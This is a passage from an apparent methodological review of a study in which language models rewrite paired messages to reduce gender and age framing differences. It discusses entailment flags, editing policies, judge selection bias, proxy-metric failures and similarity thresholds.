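Islam calls the flags screens because nobody has tested whether their cut-offs match human judgements of lost content, so they do not establish that about 60% of the rewrites changed the meaning. Entailment is also hard to interpret for this task. The rewriter had to make some messages more certain and others less certain, and changing "can" to "will" is enough to stop one sentence from following from the other. Many of the sentences are commands, such as "Join us", which are neither true nor false, so it is unclear what a correct entailment score would be.

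Other studies have also found low entailment in acceptable rewrites. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translated legal rules into formal logic and back into English. The resulting English was often wordier than the original, and an entailment model tended to treat it as a stricter rule even when the translation was faithful. Only the labels for unrelated and contradictory text clearly separated good translations from bad ones.

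*Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) tested two ways of toning down emotional text, one of which added supplementary text.

| | No supplementary text | Supplementary text |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity | 0.846 | 0.827 |
| Entailment | 95.1% | 27.8% |
| Contradiction | 1.9% | 3.6% |

The entailment rate in the second column is low because the rewrites added new content, which may still be true. The additions barely changed the cosine similarity.

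The flag rate also depends on which problems the check covers. In *CHASE* (2026), which studied content that models rewrote to rank higher, Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked 3,472 accepted rewrites by a GPT model for fabricated facts and missing citations or quotations. It found none of these problems in 93.0% of the rewrites and fabrication in 3.4%. That check is much narrower than mutual entailment, so comparing the flag rates from the two checks does not show which system was more accurate.

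Islam's flags are still worth taking seriously, because the entailment scores were mostly very high or very low, so a slightly different cut-off would probably not have changed the results much, and because some of the flagged rewrites clearly changed the content. The real error rate is unknown. To estimate it, several people would have to compare a random sample of the accepted edits with their originals.

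### Counting edits or counting pairs

An editor also needs to know how many published texts might contain a problem, which depends on how often the system edits. Islam compared several policies that used the same rewrites and acceptance rule. The fixed policy, Lower-PBI, always edits the message with the lower PBI. Adaptive-single considers an edit to either message and accepts at most one. Both-sides changes both messages or neither.

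| Policy | Pairs edited | Edits with a flag | All pairs with a flagged edit | Reduction in framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-PBI, gender | 20.9% | 62.3% | 13.0% | 0.009 |
| Adaptive-single, gender | 36.7% | 65.7% | 24.1% | 0.022 |
| Both-sides, gender | 17.9% | 66.5% | 15.5% | 0.027 |
| Lower-PBI, age | 22.5% | 59.0% | 13.3% | 0.018 |
| Adaptive-single, age | 39.3% | 58.5% | 23.0% | 0.026 |
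| Both-sides, age | 15.8% | 64.9% | 14.0% | 0.030 |

The fourth column shows exposure, the share of all pairs, edited or not, that contain at least one flagged edit. When a policy changes one message per pair, exposure equals the share of pairs edited times the share of edits flagged. For Adaptive-single and gender, that is 0.367 × 0.657, or 24.1%.

Each edit was about as likely to be flagged under Adaptive-single as under Both-sides, but Adaptive-single put many more pairs at risk of a flag because it edited more than twice as many. Among the edited gender pairs, however, flags were more common under Both-sides. About 87% of its pairs contained a flagged edit, compared with 66% for Adaptive-single, because each Both-sides pair had two chances to be flagged.

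Adaptive-single reduced the framing gap more than the fixed policy did, and it exposed more pairs. Most of its advantage came from editing more pairs rather than from choosing the better message to edit. Islam calculated that editing the same pairs without using the judge to choose between acceptable edits would have produced 64% of the advantage for gender and 57% for age.

But a larger reduction does not always require more editing. Both-sides had slightly better averages than Adaptive-single while exposing fewer pairs. The difference in framing gap between the two was small enough to be chance when measured with Gemma, and was clear only for age when measured with Olmo.

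These reductions are all tiny on a 0-to-3 scale. For gender, Adaptive-single edited 242 of the 660 pairs. Gemma's overall rating improved for 26, worsened for 5 and stayed the same for 211. About 159 of the 242 contained a flagged edit. Both-sides edited 118 pairs, of which 23 improved, none worsened and about 102 contained a flagged edit. Whole-number ratings can miss small improvements, and many of the flags may be false alarms. Even so, an editor would accept a lot of possible content drift for a difference that few readers might notice. Islam does not claim that the reductions matter to readers.

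### Why the judge that selects should not evaluate

The rewriting looks much more successful on the selection judge's own scores, because the rule accepts an edit only when those scores show a smaller framing gap.

Suppose a rewriter makes 100 edits that have no effect on the framing gap, and the judge, through random error, rates 30 of them as better, 30 as worse and 40 as the same. The rule accepts the 30 rated better. The average score of the accepted edits improves even though the framing gap has not changed.

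In a separate test of the fixed policy, the rule accepted edits to 509 of the 1,980 age pairs, so the selection judge had found a smaller framing gap in all 509. Gemma, rating the same four qualities, found a smaller gap in 120, a larger one in 44 and no change in 345. Gemma's ratings still showed a smaller gap on average, so some of the improvement was real. For gender, Gemma found an average reduction of 0.010, which could have been chance.

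*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured the same effect where correct answers were available. Models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions, and a program kept a new version if it scored better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher on that set than on questions the program had not used for selection. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Rewriting messages is a different task, but one rating of one pair is also a noisy basis for a decision.

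Using a separate evaluator removes this source of error, though the evaluator can have biases of its own. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of ways to make content more visible in AI-written answers, recommends that researchers choose a judge from a different model family than the generator, hide the experimental condition from it, randomise the order of the texts, and compare its ratings with those of people. Islam followed the first three recommendations, showing Gemma only the two messages, in random order, without indicating whether either had been edited. The human check was much weaker, since it relied on one person, whose ratings correlated with Gemma's at only about 0.26.

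The choice of evaluator matters too. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that moving to a newer or larger judge did not reliably improve judgements, and that stronger judges still favoured certain positions and longer answers. Gemma and Olmo gave individual pairs the same certainty rating only 25% of the time and the same overall rating 62% of the time. But by both models' ratings, the editing policies reduced the average framing gap.

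### When the target improves and the text gets worse

An edit can also meet its numerical target without making the messages more alike. Islam tested three methods that aimed only to reduce the difference in PBI. One changed words on the index's lists according to fixed rules. Another used every rewrite by Qwen. The third used Qwen's rewrites only if they met the PBI and text-preservation conditions, and otherwise kept the original. These are the results for gender:

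| Method | Difference in PBI | Framing gap, Gemma | Change in framing gap, Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 0.727 | 0.708 | – |
| Fixed rules | 0.309 | 0.761 | +0.063 |
| All Qwen rewrites | 0.565 | 0.798 | +0.103 |
| Filtered Qwen rewrites | 0.504 | 0.741 | +0.046 |

Every method reduced the difference in PBI but increased the framing gap according to both evaluators. The same happened for age. A developer who checked only the PBI would have chosen the fixed rules, which cut the PBI difference by more than half but made the messages less alike.

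One possible reason is that the index adds its parts together. Suppose two messages have the same number of commands and an agency of 0, but the first has a certainty of 1 and the second has a certainty of 0. Their PBIs differ by 1. Raising the second message's agency to 1 makes the PBIs equal, but the messages now differ in both agency and certainty. The index also leaves out warmth, which was higher in messages for women and rose steadily with the age of the audience.

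Gemma's framing gap rose by 0.033 with the filter and by 0.090 without it. The rise with the filter may be smaller mostly because the filter left more messages unchanged. The study does not separate the effect of ROUGE from that of the other conditions.

A content error can improve a pair's score on the evaluator's scale. In another accepted rewrite, a message addressed to "a young woman" became one addressed to "a wise senior", a phrase taken from the other message in the pair. Gemma rated the pair one point closer overall. The two messages were more alike, partly because both now addressed older people. The rewriting also made the pair more forceful on average, raising its mean PBI by 1.05.

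### Would a different threshold work better?

Islam set the threshold at 0.60 before the evaluation and later tried values from 0.50 to 0.70, changing the minimums for ROUGE-L and token overlap together. The table shows the reduction in Gemma's overall rating, which comes from a separate scoring run.

| Threshold | Words replaceable in 50 | Adaptive-single, gender | Adaptive-single, age | Both-sides, gender | Both-sides, age |
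|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 25 | 0.036 | 0.043 | 0.046 | 0.041 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 0.033 | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.027 |
| 0.70 | 15 | 0.029 | 0.018 | 0.023 | 0.014 |

A stricter threshold allowed fewer edits and so reduced the difference less. The results changed gradually, with no sudden drop to suggest where to set it. Adaptive-single still edited 33% to 35% of pairs at a threshold of 0.70, compared with 39% to 43% at 0.50, so the other conditions must have determined the outcome for most pairs.

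This supports the finding that the policies reduce the measured disparity at each of these thresholds. It does not show whether a higher threshold would protect the content, because Islam reported the flags only at 0.60. The two rewrites about energy suggest that a higher threshold might not help much. A threshold of 0.70 would have rejected the harmless rewrite, which scored 0.67, but the opening of the rewrite that changed the age group scored 0.82.

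Other researchers have chosen their thresholds differently. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which presents a dataset of detoxified hate speech, set a minimum cosine similarity of 0.70 after its researchers looked at a sample of pairs. The threshold can also depend on the purpose. When *Ensemble-Instruct* (2023) used language models to write new training tasks, it added a task only if its ROUGE-L score with every existing task was below 0.7. A score of 0.65 would therefore be low enough for a new task in *Ensemble-Instruct*, but high enough under Islam's rule for a rewrite to count as the same message.

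A single threshold for all edits is hard to defend, because a gender-fair German rewrite may need to change a fifth of the words and an English one far fewer. *VoirDire* (2026), which makes controlled changes to text to test model judges, varies its limits on word overlap and length with the kind of edit and the length of the text. For example, a request to shorten a review needs a different length limit from a request to change one word.

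A developer could also require a rewrite to pass the entailment check. *BiCon-Gate* (2026) does this for a system that rewrites colloquial claims from conversations so that software can check them. It keeps the original claim unless entailment in both directions, contradiction and semantic similarity all suggest that the rewrite has the same meaning. If Islam had required a mutual entailment score of at least 0.50, Adaptive-single would have edited only about 13% of gender pairs and 17% of age pairs, instead of 37% and 39%. The rule would have stopped the switch from young to senior women, but also blocked an unknown number of good rewrites.
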